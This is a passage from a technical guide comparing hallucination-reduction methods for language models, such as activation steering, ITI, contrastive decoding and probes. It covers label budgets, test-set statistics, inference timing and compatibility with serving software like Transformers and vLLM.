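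Even with a clean split, results can be misleading when the construction and test questions come from the same benchmark. TruthfulQA targets popular misconceptions, so a model can score higher by learning to suspect a trick. Steering directions and prompts with many TruthfulQA examples can both induce this habit. Finding out whether a method does anything more general requires testing it on questions from other sources.

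### Testing on other questions

Li and colleagues report these scores for ITI on the three question sets it wasn't prepared on.

| Question set | Without ITI (%) | With ITI (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6 | 51.3 | 4.7 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 91.1 | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 35.7 | 40.2 | 4.5 |

Natural Questions contains real Google searches, TriviaQA contains questions by trivia enthusiasts, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For the first two, GPT-4 wrote a plausible false answer to each question, and the model scored a point if it gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one. Guessing would score 50 percent, so ITI raised the model's score on Natural Questions from just below chance to just above it. The test is also weak evidence of what the model would write if asked the same question.

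The gains suggest that ITI learned more than TruthfulQA's style. However, the transfer test included no other method that used the same number of labelled examples, and a prompt containing the same TruthfulQA examples might have transferred just as well.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews evidence that steering vectors often transfer poorly when the prompt changes, and that a vector with a good average effect can do nothing, or the opposite of what was intended, on some inputs. Each pair of examples used to construct a vector gives a difference between two internal states. In Braun's own experiments on 36 sets of two-option questions, steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. A team can measure this without extra labels before it searches for settings.

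### How many test questions are enough

Labels used for testing don't count towards a method's budget, but they limit what the comparison can show. If a model answers a share p of n test questions correctly, the standard error of its score is roughly

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one. The table gives the standard error for a score of 50 percent, where it is largest.

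| Test questions | Example | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Half of a 10 percent sample of TruthfulQA | 7.9 |
| 229 | StrategyQA, as used by Liu and colleagues | 3.3 |
| 817 | All of TruthfulQA | 1.7 |
| 1,319 | GSM8K's test set | 1.4 |
| 3,610 | Natural Questions, as used for ITI | 0.8 |

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest of these sizes. Its method maps internal states into a larger space, steers them there and maps the result back. The truthfulness test splits 81 TruthfulQA questions evenly between building the steering vector and evaluating it. The unmodified models gave true answers to 70.0 and 45.0 percent of the test questions, which is consistent with a test set of 40 questions, each worth 2.5 percentage points.

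The method raised the main score from 38.5 to 42.7 on Gemma-2-2B and from 34.9 to 39.1 on Llama-3-8B. Each gain is about 4.2 points, equivalent to fewer than two of the 40 questions. The reported spread of about one point is the variation across five runs of the method, which uses a random projection. It doesn't measure how much the score would change with a different 40 questions, which is the larger uncertainty.

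Pham and colleagues also tried eleven steering strengths and reported the best for each method and model. All 81 questions were already assigned to building or evaluation, so they appear to have chosen the strength using the test questions. Even if all eleven strengths were equally good, the highest of their noisy scores would tend to exceed the true value.

Two methods that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely than the table suggests, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Let b be the number that only the new method gets right and c the number that only the old one gets right. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

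√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 40 questions, b = 3 and c = 1, the gain is 5 points and the standard error is 4.9, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. To detect a gain of 4 points at two standard errors, a team needs about 250 questions if the methods disagree on a tenth of them, and about 500 if they disagree on a fifth. Without the pairing, the team would need about 1,200 questions.

These formulas suit scores that count each answer as right or wrong. For a score calculated by multiplying other scores, such as TruthfulQA's main score, a team can use the bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the test questions. Liu and colleagues report bootstrap intervals for their main results, and these matter because some of the differences are small. On AQuA, a set of 254 algebra questions, USteer raised Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy from 54.7 to 55.1 percent, a difference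 of one question.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

A team with few labels might want to use them both to train a probe that detects hallucination and to steer the model along the direction the probe finds. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether one direction can do both. They asked seven models, ranging from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, the same 500 TriviaQA questions. They trained probes to separate right answers from wrong ones, using internal states from just before the answer and from its first few tokens. For steering, they took the difference between the average states for right and wrong answers at the best probe's layer. They added this difference to the model's state once, just before the answer began, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations.

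The probes could detect some errors, with AUCs from 0.58 to 0.73. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random right one, and 0.5 is guessing. But steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

The models' accuracies imply more than 14,000 attempts to correct a wrong answer. If the steering had changed many of those answers, a few should have become correct by chance. The fact that none did suggests that the steering hardly affected the text or was applied incorrectly. A team repeating the experiment should count how many answers changed in any way.

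The intervention was also much narrower than ITI, which shifts 48 heads by 15 standard deviations at every token. Roy and colleagues accept that a broader intervention might succeed. Their result therefore doesn't contradict ITI's gains, but it shows that a probe's accuracy is no evidence that steering will work.

ITI's results support this. With two-fold cross-validation, shifting the heads along the directions the probes had learned raised the main score from 30.5 to 34.8, while shifting them along the difference between the average states for true and false answers raised it to 42.3. The direction that best separated true from false was therefore not the best one for changing what the model wrote. The labels used to choose a steering method's settings should be grades of written answers, including answers that were right before the edit and wrong after it.

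The study also compared the probes with a detector that needs no labelled training examples, the model's average confidence in the tokens it wrote. Confidence had the higher AUC in five of the seven models. The largest gap was in Pythia-6.9B, where confidence scored 0.761 and the probe 0.660. (The paper's abstract lists this gap as 0.157, but the difference between these scores is 0.101.) A probe can still be useful because it can flag a question before the model writes anything, while this confidence score is available only after the answer is written.

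### Plotting score against label budget

A comparison at one budget can favour whichever method suits that number of labels. Li and colleagues found that ITI's truthfulness levelled off early as they added training questions. Its main score was 43.5 with 5 percent of TruthfulQA and 42.3 with half of it, though the two experiments differed in other ways. *LinEAS* (2025) tests a steering method that learns its edits to all layers together, and reports gains on TruthfulQA once there were enough samples. With 1,024 samples, accuracy rose by up to almost 5 points on one multiple-choice measure and 7 on another. Each sample pairs a question with one answer, and the 1,024 samples come from at most about 409 questions, half the benchmark.

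Few-shot prompting may now benefit from larger budgets too. LLaMA-7B's short prompt limited the 2023 test to a small set of examples, whereas current models can read several hundred short questions and answers at once. A team can find out which method makes best use of its labels by plotting score against label budget:

1. Set aside the test questions before doing anything else. Several hundred is a reasonable minimum for gains of a few points.
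2. Choose a range of budgets, such as 0, 10, 40, 160 and 640 labelled questions. Count every question used for construction or selection, and record how many labelled answers come with them.
3. Give every method the same questions at each budget, and let each divide them between construction and selection in whatever way suits it.
4. Include a few-shot prompt at every budget above zero, fine-tuning where the team has access to the weights, and the prompt combined with each steering method.
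5. Repeat each budget with several random draws of labelled questions. Plot the average and the spread, because a lucky set of 40 examples can make any method look good.

At zero labelled examples, the plot should show the unmodified model, a carefully written instruction, and methods such as CAD with settings fixed in advance. If those settings come from a published search, the plot should include a note of this. A steering vector downloaded from another team should appear at the number of labels that team used, even though the new team needs no labels of its own.

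Some methods can't run with very few labels, so they will have no results at the smallest label budgets. If a method needs 160 labelled questions to match the best result achieved without labels, a team with only 40 has no reason to use it, however well it performs with 640.

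## Measuring the extra cost of each answer

A team also has to time the running system, because a plot of score against label budget doesn't show how long each answer takes. Six quantities matter, but published comparisons usually include only one or two.

| Quantity | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Forward passes per token | How many times the model runs to choose one token, on average |
| Prompt-processing time | Time from the request to the first token of the answer |
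| Time per token | Average time between later tokens |
| Time per answer | Time from the request to the last token |
| Peak memory | The most memory in use at any moment on the GPUs, the graphics processors that run the model |
| Throughput | Answers or tokens per second when the server processes many requests together, which is called batching |

For a single request, the time per answer is

T = P + (N − 1)D

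where P is the prompt-processing time, N is the number of tokens in the answer and D is the time per token. Processing the prompt already produces the first token, which leaves N − 1 steps. A yes-or-no answer is about one token long, so its time is nearly all P. A 100-token caption takes 99 further steps, so D usually matters more.

A figure in milliseconds per token is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task. *HTDC* reports 60.77 ms per token for an unmodified vision-language model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same figure, 60.88 ms, for Llama-3.3-70B. The first figure comes from MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, and is mostly the time needed to process a picture and a question. The second is for written answers of up to 2,048 tokens from a far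 larger model running on four H100 GPUs.

### When answers change length

Users notice the time per answer, which depends on the answer's length as well as the time per token, so measuring only the time per token can miss a slowdown. Herbster and colleagues found that adding a fixed steering vector left the time per token unchanged. In a separate test, they used a fixed vector to make the model more compassionate, and at high strengths its answers grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. At roughly 61 ms per token, this would increase the time per answer from 22 seconds to 61. These strengths were higher than the one they recommend, and steering for honesty didn't lengthen answers.

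Shorter answers cause the opposite error. If a contrastive decoder doubles the time per token but cuts captions from 100 tokens to 60, the time per caption rises by only about a fifth. Some of the time saved by shorter captions comes from leaving out description. Reporting both the time per token and the average answer length makes both errors visible.

### What each kind of method should cost

How a method works roughly predicts its inference overhead, which is useful for checking measurements. In the table, r is the share of steps at which a selective method intervenes.

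| Kind of method | Passes per token | Prompt processing | Main extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full contrast (VCD, CAD) | 2 | Up to twice as long | A second cache |
| Layer contrast (DoLa) | 1, plus extra readouts | Almost unchanged | Little |
| Selective contrast (HTDC) | 1 + 2r | Depends on when it triggers | Caches for the altered inputs |
| Steering | 1 | Almost unchanged | The vector |
| Few-shot prompting | 1 | Longer, unless cached | A longer cache |
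| Sampling k answers | k per token of one answer | Once, if the samples share it | Up to k answer caches |
| Drafting and verifying | 1 per token written in any call | Once per call | Any additional models |

**Full contrast.** The second prompt can be as long as the first, as in VCD, which uses a noised image, or much shorter, as in CAD, which leaves out the document. With a 2,000-token document and a 50-token question, CAD's second prompt adds only about 2 percent to the number of prompt tokens.

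Two passes can take less than twice as long as one. When a GPU generates text for one request, it spends most of each step fetching the model's weights from memory. Software that runs both passes side by side fetches the weights only once, so the second pass can add fairly little time. Running them one after the other doubles the time.

The second cache is easy to estimate. A model built like LLaMA-7B stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers for every token, which at two bytes per number takes

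2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 524,288 bytes, or 512 KiB.

LLaVA-1.5-7B turns an image into 576 tokens, so a second version of the image adds 288 MiB to the key-value cache for every request in progress. Many newer models share keys and values between attention heads, which makes the added memory several times smaller.

DoLa contrasts a model's final layer with earlier layers, and its main extra work is the readouts from those earlier layers. In LLaMA-7B, one readout multiplies a vector of 4,096 numbers by a matrix with 32,000 rows, which takes about 131 million multiplications, or 2 percent of a full pass. Chuang and colleagues measured DoLa at 1.01 to 1.08 times the normal decoding time on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. A readout takes a larger share of the computation in newer small models with larger vocabularies. In Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, it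 takes about 7 percent of a pass.

**Selective contrast.** HTDC tracks how the model's preference among likely tokens changes from layer to layer. If the preference is unstable, HTDC runs two more passes, one with weakened visual evidence and one with the meaning of the question removed. The expected number of passes per token is 1 + 2r, where r is the fraction of tokens that trigger the extra passes.

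This formula assumes that all passes take equally long, which can be badly wrong for long answers. An altered input has no cache unless it has been running alongside the main one, so the first trigger has to process the whole altered prompt. Suppose a prompt takes 100 ms to process, each later token takes 25 ms, and five steps of a 100-token caption trigger both extra passes. The formula predicts about 10 percent more work. The caption actually takes about 16 percent longer if the software keeps the altered caches after the first trigger, and about 39 percent longer if it rebuilds them every time.

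Steering by adding a vector to one layer takes a few thousand additions in a pass that needs billions of operations. A fixed vector folded into the weights adds no operations. Two of the methods that Herbster and colleagues tested steer only the tokens that fall on the wrong side of a boundary. They check and correct the state within the same pass, so a higher trigger rate adds almost no computation.

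**Few-shot prompting** adds examples to every prompt, but if they are the same each time and come first, the server can process them once and reuse the stored keys and values. At 512 KiB per token, 1,000 tokens of examples take about 500 MiB, which many requests can share. Each new token still attends to the examples, so D rises a little. A system that picks different examples for each question loses most of the saving.

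A system that samples ten answers and checks whether they agree generates ten times as many tokens. If it samples them in parallel, the user may wait only slightly longer, but the server still does far more work. Yang and colleagues compare this with ways of estimating confidence that need less compute. Asking the model whether it can answer and reading the probability of "Yes" usually takes one token, and a trained probe takes less compute than generating one token. Verification adds whole model calls, each with a prompt to process and text to generate.

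### What the published timings show

Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison here, in *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*. They timed seven systems on CHAIR captions, using LLaVA-7B on one A6000 GPU.

| Method | Time per caption (s) | Relative time | Peak memory (MB) | Relative memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 3.19 | 1.00 | 14,945 | 1.00 |
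| Contrastive Neuron Steering | 3.64 | 1.14 | 15,226 | 1.02 |
| VCD | 6.44 | 2.02 | 15,749 | 1.05 |
| M3ID | 6.52 | 2.04 | 15,575 | 1.04 |
| Woodpecker | 9.76 | 3.06 | 22,199 | 1.49 |
| HALC | 20.64 | 6.47 | 23,084 | 1.54 |
| OPERA | 22.64 | 7.10 | 22,706 | 1.52 |

VCD and M3ID, both contrastive decoders, come close to the predicted factor of two. Woodpecker and HALC use extra models to check what is in the image, which helps explain their memory use. OPERA keeps several candidate answers and goes back to rewrite part of the text when the attention pattern looks suspicious, so counting the passes for a single answer would greatly underestimate its overhead.

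Lyu and colleagues propose Contrastive Neuron Steering, which changes the representation of the image before the language model receives it, so it adds time during prompt processing. If all of the extra 0.45 seconds falls there, a one-word answer would also take 0.45 seconds longer, and the 14 percent overhead would apply only to captions of about this length.

*YARD* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to contrast two predictions by sharing work between them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, both predictions use the same first 10 layers. The reference prediction then drops the detailed image tokens and goes through the other 22 layers with only a coarse summary of the image. By layer count, each token should take 1 + 22/32, or about 1.69, passes, but the measured time rose by a factor of only 1.23. Running the two branches in parallel could account for some of the difference.

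Three of the papers timed VCD, and two of them also timed Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD), which alters the instruction instead of the image.

| | Lyu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | *HTDC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | CHAIR captions | Not stated with the timing | MME questions |
| Hardware | One A6000 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Unmodified model | 3.19 s | 2.6 s | 60.77 ms |
| VCD | 6.44 s (2.02×) | 5.1 s (1.96×) | 168.80 ms (2.78×) |
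| ICD | – | 4.3 s (1.65×) | 169.75 ms (2.79×) |
| The paper's own method | 3.64 s (1.14×) | 3.2 s (1.23×) | 71.08 ms (1.17×) |

ICD adds 65 percent to the running time in one test and 179 percent in the other, although it makes two passes per token in both. The task may explain part of the difference, since most of the time in MME is spent processing the prompt. Slow code may explain more. In the MME test, VCD's second pass took 108 ms, compared with 61 ms for the normal pass.

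This also affects HTDC's result. It triggered at 5.3 percent of steps, averaging 1.107 passes per step, yet its time rose by 17 percent. At 108 ms per extra pass, the expected increase would be 19 percent. If the extra passes were as fast as the normal one, HTDC would probably add closer to 11 percent to the time, and VCD about 100 percent.

Steering has the clearest timing result. On 80 prompts, Herbster and colleagues measured 60.88 ms per token without steering, 60.62 ms with a fixed vector, and 60.84 and 61.29 ms with their two selective methods. These times differ by at most about 1 percent, and the fixed vector was faster than no steering, so the differences are noise. Peak memory rose from 141.7 to 142.0 GB.

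### How the trigger rate changes the overhead

A selective method's average overhead depends on the questions as well as the code. *MHSA* (Ding, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to separate the two effects. Its method runs the model once, then feeds the model's attention over the image into a small trained detector. If the detector predicts a hallucination, a second network corrects the attention and the model runs again.

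They timed Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 POPE questions, using an H20 GPU. The average time rose from 113.1 to 161.2 ms, or 43 percent. The 87.7 percent of questions that needed no correction took 115.1 ms on average, so the detector costs only about 2 ms. The other 12.3 percent took 486.4 ms. For a trigger rate r, the expected time in milliseconds is therefore

115.1(1 − r) + 486.4r = 115.1 + 371.3r.

The table applies this formula to other trigger rates, and 1 + 2r to HTDC.

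| Trigger rate | MHSA time (ms) | Relative to the unmodified model | HTDC passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 122.5 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 5.3% | 134.8 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| 12.3% | 160.8 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 226.5 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 300.8 | 2.66 | 2.00 |

Once MHSA corrects about 30 percent of answers, it is no longer faster than a method that doubles the time of every answer. HTDC makes an average of two passes per token at a trigger rate of 50 percent, and more passes than VCD at higher rates.

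Ding and colleagues expect the detector to trigger much less often in ordinary use, because POPE includes questions designed to provoke hallucination. That is plausible for everyday photographs, but the detector was trained on the same kind of questions it was tested on. On X-rays or scanned forms, it might raise more false alarms, or it might miss errors and trigger rarely, making its overhead look low. A team can estimate the overhead without labels by running the detector on a sample of real requests and counting how often it triggers.

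The trigger rate may also depend on the form of the answer. HTDC's 5.3 percent comes from questions with about one decision each. A caption contains many words, such as "the" and "of", that depend little on the image, so a smaller share of steps might trigger, but there could still be several triggers per caption.

In the MHSA timings, corrected answers took 486.4 ms on average, but the median was 205.5 ms, a little under twice the normal time, as one would expect from two passes. The slower half must therefore have averaged at least 767 ms. If every correction had taken the median time, the overall overhead would have been about 12 percent instead of 43. Some of the slow cases could be start-up delays, which would affect the average less in a longer test, or they could be a permanent feature of the code. Users would notice the difference, so the results should include a separate figure for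 the slowest answers.

### From one request to a busy server

All three comparisons of rival methods come from researchers who were proposing one with lower overhead, and in each the new method was the fastest after the unmodified model. This could happen without bad faith, because researchers know how to make their own code run fast and often run a competitor's code without optimizing it. The spread in ICD's overhead suggests how large the effect could be.

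Most of the timings also use short answers, about one token for MME and POPE and a few sentences for captions. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers would have to compute the contrast at every token, so the extra wait could grow from seconds to minutes.

None of these papers measures throughput under batching. Ding and colleagues list a fall from 8.84 to 6.20 samples per second, but these figures are just 1,000 divided by the average times in milliseconds. Herbster and colleagues tested one request at a time and say they make no claim about batched serving.

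A second pass could add more overhead on a busy server than in a test with one request. In that test, it can use computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Other users' tokens already fill that capacity on a busy server, so a contrastive decoder may come close to halving throughput even if it adds only 65 percent to the time of a single answer. Its second cache also takes memory that could have held another user's request.

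Selective methods face an additional difficulty if the server finishes the current step for every request before starting the next. Suppose 32 requests run together and each independently triggers HTDC at 5.3 percent of steps. The chance that at least one of them triggers at a given step is

1 − 0.947³² ≈ 0.82

so all 32 users would wait for extra passes at about four steps in five. Smarter scheduling could avoid some of this, if the serving software supports it. Steering should keep its low overhead under batching, since it adds no passes and no second cache, but that is a prediction and a team should test it.

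### A timing checklist

1. Record the model, the number and type of GPUs, the numerical precision, the software versions and the decoding rule.
2. Run every method in the same software on the same prompts. If a competitor's code works only in another library, time the unmodified model there too and compare the ratios.
3. Discard the first few requests, which include start-up delays, and make sure the GPU has finished before stopping the clock.
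4. Include everything the method does for a request, such as adding noise to an image, retrieving pages, running a detector or calling another model.
5. Measure prompt-processing time and time per token separately, and report the average number of tokens per answer. Then repeat the test with every method writing the same number of tokens.
6. Use the answer lengths that users will get, with at least one short task and one long one.
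7. Time the unmodified model several times. A difference between methods that is no larger than the difference between these runs is noise.
8. Report the median and the 95th percentile as well as the mean.
9. Record peak memory across all GPUs, including those that run additional models.
10. Measure throughput with 1, 8 and 32 simultaneous requests, and at the largest number that fits in memory. Test few-shot prompts with prompt caching on and off.
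11. For a selective method, report the trigger rate on the benchmark and on a sample of real requests, with separate times for answers that triggered it and answers that didn't.

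## Checking which models, decoding rules and serving software a method works with

Many methods don't run on the team's model and server, so the team can rule some out by checking what its model and software allow before labelling or timing anything. A steering vector can't be used on a model that returns only text, and a decoder that works in a research script may have no equivalent in production software. Much research code runs in Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face, while many services run on vLLM, open-source software built to answer many requests at once.

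### Five levels of access

Most of the placements below follow Huang, who lists the access that representative methods need.

| Access | What the team can do | Methods this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts and receive answers | Few-shot prompting, FreshPrompt, RARR, Chain-of-Verification, comparing sampled answers |
| Token probabilities | See how probable the chosen token and a few alternatives were | Confidence scores for declining to answer |
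| Full logits | See a score for every token and choose the next one | CAD, VCD |
| Internal states | Read or edit states and attention during a forward pass | DoLa, HTDC, OPERA, probes, steering |
| Weights | Change the model itself | ITI written into bias terms, CASAL, fine-tuning |

Some serving software lets a method read a model's internal states but not edit them. DoLa and probes only read these states, but steering has to edit them, so it won't work with such software.

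Text-only methods work on any closed commercial model. Methods that need full logits, internal states or weights cannot be used on these models unless the provider runs them for its customers, as it might with fine-tuning. Access to token probabilities depends on the provider and the model, and a new release can remove it. The team should check the current documentation for its exact model to see how many alternatives come with each token and whether a request can continue an unfinished answer.

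If the interface offers both, a team can approximate CAD by sending each request with and without the document. Suppose the interface returns the 20 most probable tokens. With the document, "Two" has probability 0.5 and "Three" has 0.4. Without it, "Two" has 0.7 and "Three" is missing from the list. The last token listed has probability 0.002, so "Three" has at most that. At α = 1, "Three" therefore scores at least 2 log 0.4 − log 0.002, or 4.38, against −1.03 for "Two". The team can choose "Three" without knowing its exact score, but it couldn't reliably rank two tokens that were both missing from that list. This approach is slow, because a 100-token answer takes 200 requests.

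### Greedy choice, sampling and beam search

A system can use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or random sampling. It can also use beam search, which extends several unfinished answers at once and keeps those with the highest total probability.

Steering works with any of these decoding rules because it changes the internal states before the model computes its scores. The best steering strength may differ between rules, so a team that chose its strength under greedy decoding should check it again before switching to sampling.

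OPERA replaces the usual decoding rule with a beam search that lowers the score of candidates in which recent tokens all attend heavily to one earlier token, a pattern that often precedes invented objects. If the pattern persists, OPERA goes back to that earlier token and tries a different continuation. It can't run under ordinary greedy decoding or sampling, so the fair baseline is plain beam search with the same number of beams. This baseline still can't go back and correct an early mistake. Huang recommends giving all methods the same budget of tokens or time, whether or not they backtrack.

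CAD and VCD change the scores but not the rule for choosing the next token, so a system can pick the highest score or sample from the adjusted distribution. Beam search needs the adjusted scores to be normalised first, because it adds up log-probabilities, which are never positive, while contrast scores can be, like the 0.47 for "black" in the earlier example. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* warns that the library's beam search assumes normalised scores but doesn't normalise them again after a custom adjustment. Unless the `renormalize_logits` setting is turned on to do this, the search may keep the wrong candidates.

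*HTDC* is less flexible than CAD or VCD. It takes the candidate with the highest corrected score, but replaces the model's original choice only if the new candidate scores higher by at least a small margin. A team that wants to sample would have to change this selection step. Methods that compare several sampled answers require sampling, since greedy decoding would produce the same answer every time.

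Hidden defaults can also make a comparison unfair. If the user sets no decoding options, the library first looks for them in a file supplied with the model, according to Hugging Face's *Generation*, so the same script may use different settings for two models. The 2025 guide Hugging Face's *Generation strategies* gives a default limit of 20 new tokens for greedy search. A caption cut off at 20 tokens has little room for invented objects. The team should therefore set the rule, temperature, penalties and maximum length explicitly for every method. (Whether a contrastive decoder gains only by making sampling nearly greedy needs a separate test.)

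### Where an edit persists

Adding a vector after layer 13 of a 32-layer model changes the keys and values that layers 14 to 32 compute at that position. The software caches these, so later tokens attend to the edited versions. The same addition after the last layer changes one prediction and doesn't affect the cache.

| Position of the edit | Tokens it can change | What stays in the cache |
|---|---|---|
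| Last prompt position | The first token directly, later ones through the cache | One edited position |
| All prompt positions | The whole answer | The edited prompt, including any document in it |
| Each new token | Every token after the first | A growing number of edited positions |

A model computes the first token of its answer at the last prompt position, so a steering method that edits only newly generated tokens can't change a one-token answer, such as a yes or no on POPE. Herbster and colleagues offer two modes, one that edits all tokens including the prompt and one that edits only generated tokens, and treat the choice as a setting alongside layer and strength. Anyone who publishes a steering vector should list the token positions it was chosen for.

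Some methods for vision-language models edit the prompt's cached keys and values, which later tokens attend to. Others take a summary from the end of the prompt and add it to each later step. Huang notes that the effects of both can persist through the answer, but that the second kind leaves the prompt's cached keys and values unchanged.

Steering the prompt can also conflict with prefix caching, which reuses the keys and values of a shared opening across requests. If one request steers the prompt and the next doesn't, the second could reuse the edited keys and values. The server has to keep a separate cache for each combination of steering vector and strength, or turn off prefix caching for steered requests.

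Edits to new tokens leave the original prompt's cache valid, but the problem can return in a conversation, because the first answer becomes part of the second prompt. The edits carry over if the server reuses the cached answer, but disappear if it processes the text again without steering. The same conversation could then continue differently depending on how busy the server was.

According to vLLM's guide to its current engine, the scheduler treats prompt and output tokens the same way and splits long prompts into chunks by default. The last position in a chunk may be in the middle of the prompt, so the steering code has to track each request's position itself to find where the prompt ends.

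### Conflicts with faster serving

A second decoding branch needs its own key-value cache, and the server has to add the same chosen token to both branches before either can continue. Some decoders need more than two branches. Contrastive Decoding with Abstention combines predictions from the question alone, the question with its context, and a prompt that calls for abstention, and it uses content-free prompts to set their weights. General serving software treats the branches as unrelated requests unless someone writes code to synchronize them.

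**Fused attention kernels** are fast routines that compute attention without storing the full table of weights between positions. Methods that read this table, such as OPERA and MHSA, may therefore not work with them. The table is large. For a model with 32 heads and a prompt of 8,192 tokens, it takes

32 × 8,192² × 2 = 4,294,967,296 bytes, or 4 GiB, per layer

at two bytes per weight. Each new token adds only one row per head, or 512 KiB per layer, so reading attention is much more expensive during prompt processing than during the answer.

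A method that only needs to change attention can sometimes use a mask, a table of numbers that the software adds to the attention scores. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that the basic routine and PyTorch's built-in SDPA accept a custom numerical mask, but FlashAttention-2 and FlexAttention need other formats. Such a mask applies equally to every head, so a method that targets individual heads needs its own attention function. If the developer registers that function without a matching mask function, Transformers passes no mask and gives no error message, and the model may attend to padding or later tokens that should be masked.

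The model can further restrict the choice of attention routine. According to Hugging Face's *gpt oss*, SDPA doesn't work with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models because they need the attention scores before the softmax step. A method written for SDPA would need another routine with these models. If a method requires a slower routine, the team should still time the unmodified model with its fastest one, because the lost speed is part of the method's overhead.

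**Speculative decoding** uses a small model to draft several tokens, which the main model checks in one pass. A contrastive decoder has to check the draft against the adjusted scores, so both branches must process it. If the software checks only the normal scores, greedy decoding gives the same answer as the unmodified model. A simple test is to run greedy decoding with and without drafting. The answers should match, apart from small rounding differences.

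Steering needs only one branch, but it can still make drafting less efficient. If each drafted token has an independent chance a of acceptance, and the small model drafts k tokens, the average number of tokens per main-model pass is

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ.

With k = 4 drafted tokens, each main-model pass produces an average of 3.36 tokens at an acceptance rate of a = 0.8 and 2.31 at a = 0.6. If steering lowered the acceptance rate from 0.8 to 0.6 by making the main model's predictions differ more from the draft model's, each answer would take 46 percent more main-model passes. A timing test without speculative decoding would miss this slowdown.

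**Batching** is simple when every request uses the same steering vector, since the server can add it everywhere, but harder when some requests need different strengths or no steering. *vllm lens*, which describes a plug-in for reading and steering internal states, explains that vLLM mixes tokens from several requests in one forward pass. The plug-in uses the boundaries between requests to match each vector to the right tokens. Testing one request at a time can't reveal mistakes in this matching, so the team should check that an unsteered request gives the same greedy answer in a batch with steered requests as it does alone.

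**Quantisation** stores a model's weights with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, to save memory. The rounding changes the model's internal states, so a vector built on the full-precision model may not work as well on the quantised one. Methods that use a threshold could be more sensitive than those that add a fixed vector, because a small shift can move a state across the threshold and switch the correction on or off. Servers can also compress the key-value cache separately, which changes the stored keys and values that later tokens attend to.

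A team can run the same labelled examples through the full-precision and compressed versions of the model and compare the resulting directions. If these differ more than directions computed from two random halves of the examples at full precision, the team should rebuild the vector. Even if they agree, it should test a few strengths again and grade the written answers. The team should list the compressed version as a new model in its inventory until this check is complete.

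### What Transformers and vLLM support

DoLa, the method of Chuang and colleagues, has become harder to use in Transformers. In September 2025 it was a built-in option with two presets, the upper half of the layers for short answers and the lower half for longer reasoning. Version 5.11 lists only greedy decoding, sampling, beam search, beam search with sampling, and assisted decoding, the library's name for speculative decoding. DoLa's code is now in a separate repository, and users have to let the library run it in place of its own generation loop. Old DoLa scripts may therefore need changes or an older version of Transformers.

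CAD has a close built-in equivalent, classifier-free guidance, which takes a weighted average of the scores from two prompts. The weights are γ and 1 − γ, where γ is the guidance scale. Setting γ to 1 + α gives CAD's weights of 1 + α and −α, so α = 0.5 corresponds to γ = 1.5. The user supplies the question without its document as the "negative prompt", an option that Hugging Face calls experimental. The model's pass over this second prompt can keep its own cache. VCD still needs custom code, because the negative prompt takes text tokens and VCD needs a second image.

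Steering works in Transformers through PyTorch hooks, small functions that run when the model reaches a chosen layer. Herbster and colleagues steered their models this way and used vLLM only for the model that judged the answers. Speculative decoding is more limited. Hugging Face's *Assisted decoding* says it supports greedy search and sampling but not batched inputs.

vLLM supports speculative decoding, prefix caching and LoRA adapters, but not always together. vLLM's *Features* marks speculative decoding and LoRA as incompatible, so a team that fine-tunes with a separate adapter could lose the speed gained from drafting. That table still has a column for best-of sampling, which the engine guide lists as removed, so the team should test the combination on its own version.

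vLLM used to accept a different function for changing token scores with each request, but the current engine accepts only functions that the operator sets at startup. NVIDIA's Dynamo, which can run vLLM, can pass a custom function the token IDs and scores at each step, according to the company's *Logits Processing*. This is enough to penalise a word, but a contrastive decoder must get the scores from the second prompt some other way.

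By default, vLLM reports token probabilities from before any scoring function adjusts them. If a contrastive decoder runs as a scoring function, the reported probabilities describe the unmodified model, not the distribution that produced the answer. A team that uses probabilities to decide when the model should decline to answer should select the processed values instead. Requesting probabilities for the prompt's own tokens makes vLLM ignore the prefix cache and reprocess the whole prompt, which removes much of the saving from a shared few-shot prompt.

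vLLM's *extract hidden states* describes a built-in tool for reading internal states. The files can be very large. In vLLM's example, four layers of Qwen3-8B produce 268 MB for a sequence of about 8,000 tokens. A probe that needs only the last position would use 32 KiB of that, so it matters whether the tool can save that position alone.

Methods that edit internal states can run on vLLM with a plug-in, which has to keep up with vLLM's own changes. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) says that vLLM's restrictions on internal states prevent activation steering, and introduces an open-source plug-in that can read and change those states. The plug-in from *vllm lens* accepts steering vectors with each request. A team can avoid needing a plug-in by writing a fixed shift into the model's bias terms, as ITI allows, if vLLM's code for that model accepts those terms. Every request to that copy of the model then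 gets the same shift.

### A compatibility table

In this table, "custom code" means that the team has to write or adapt the method, which could take an afternoon or several weeks.

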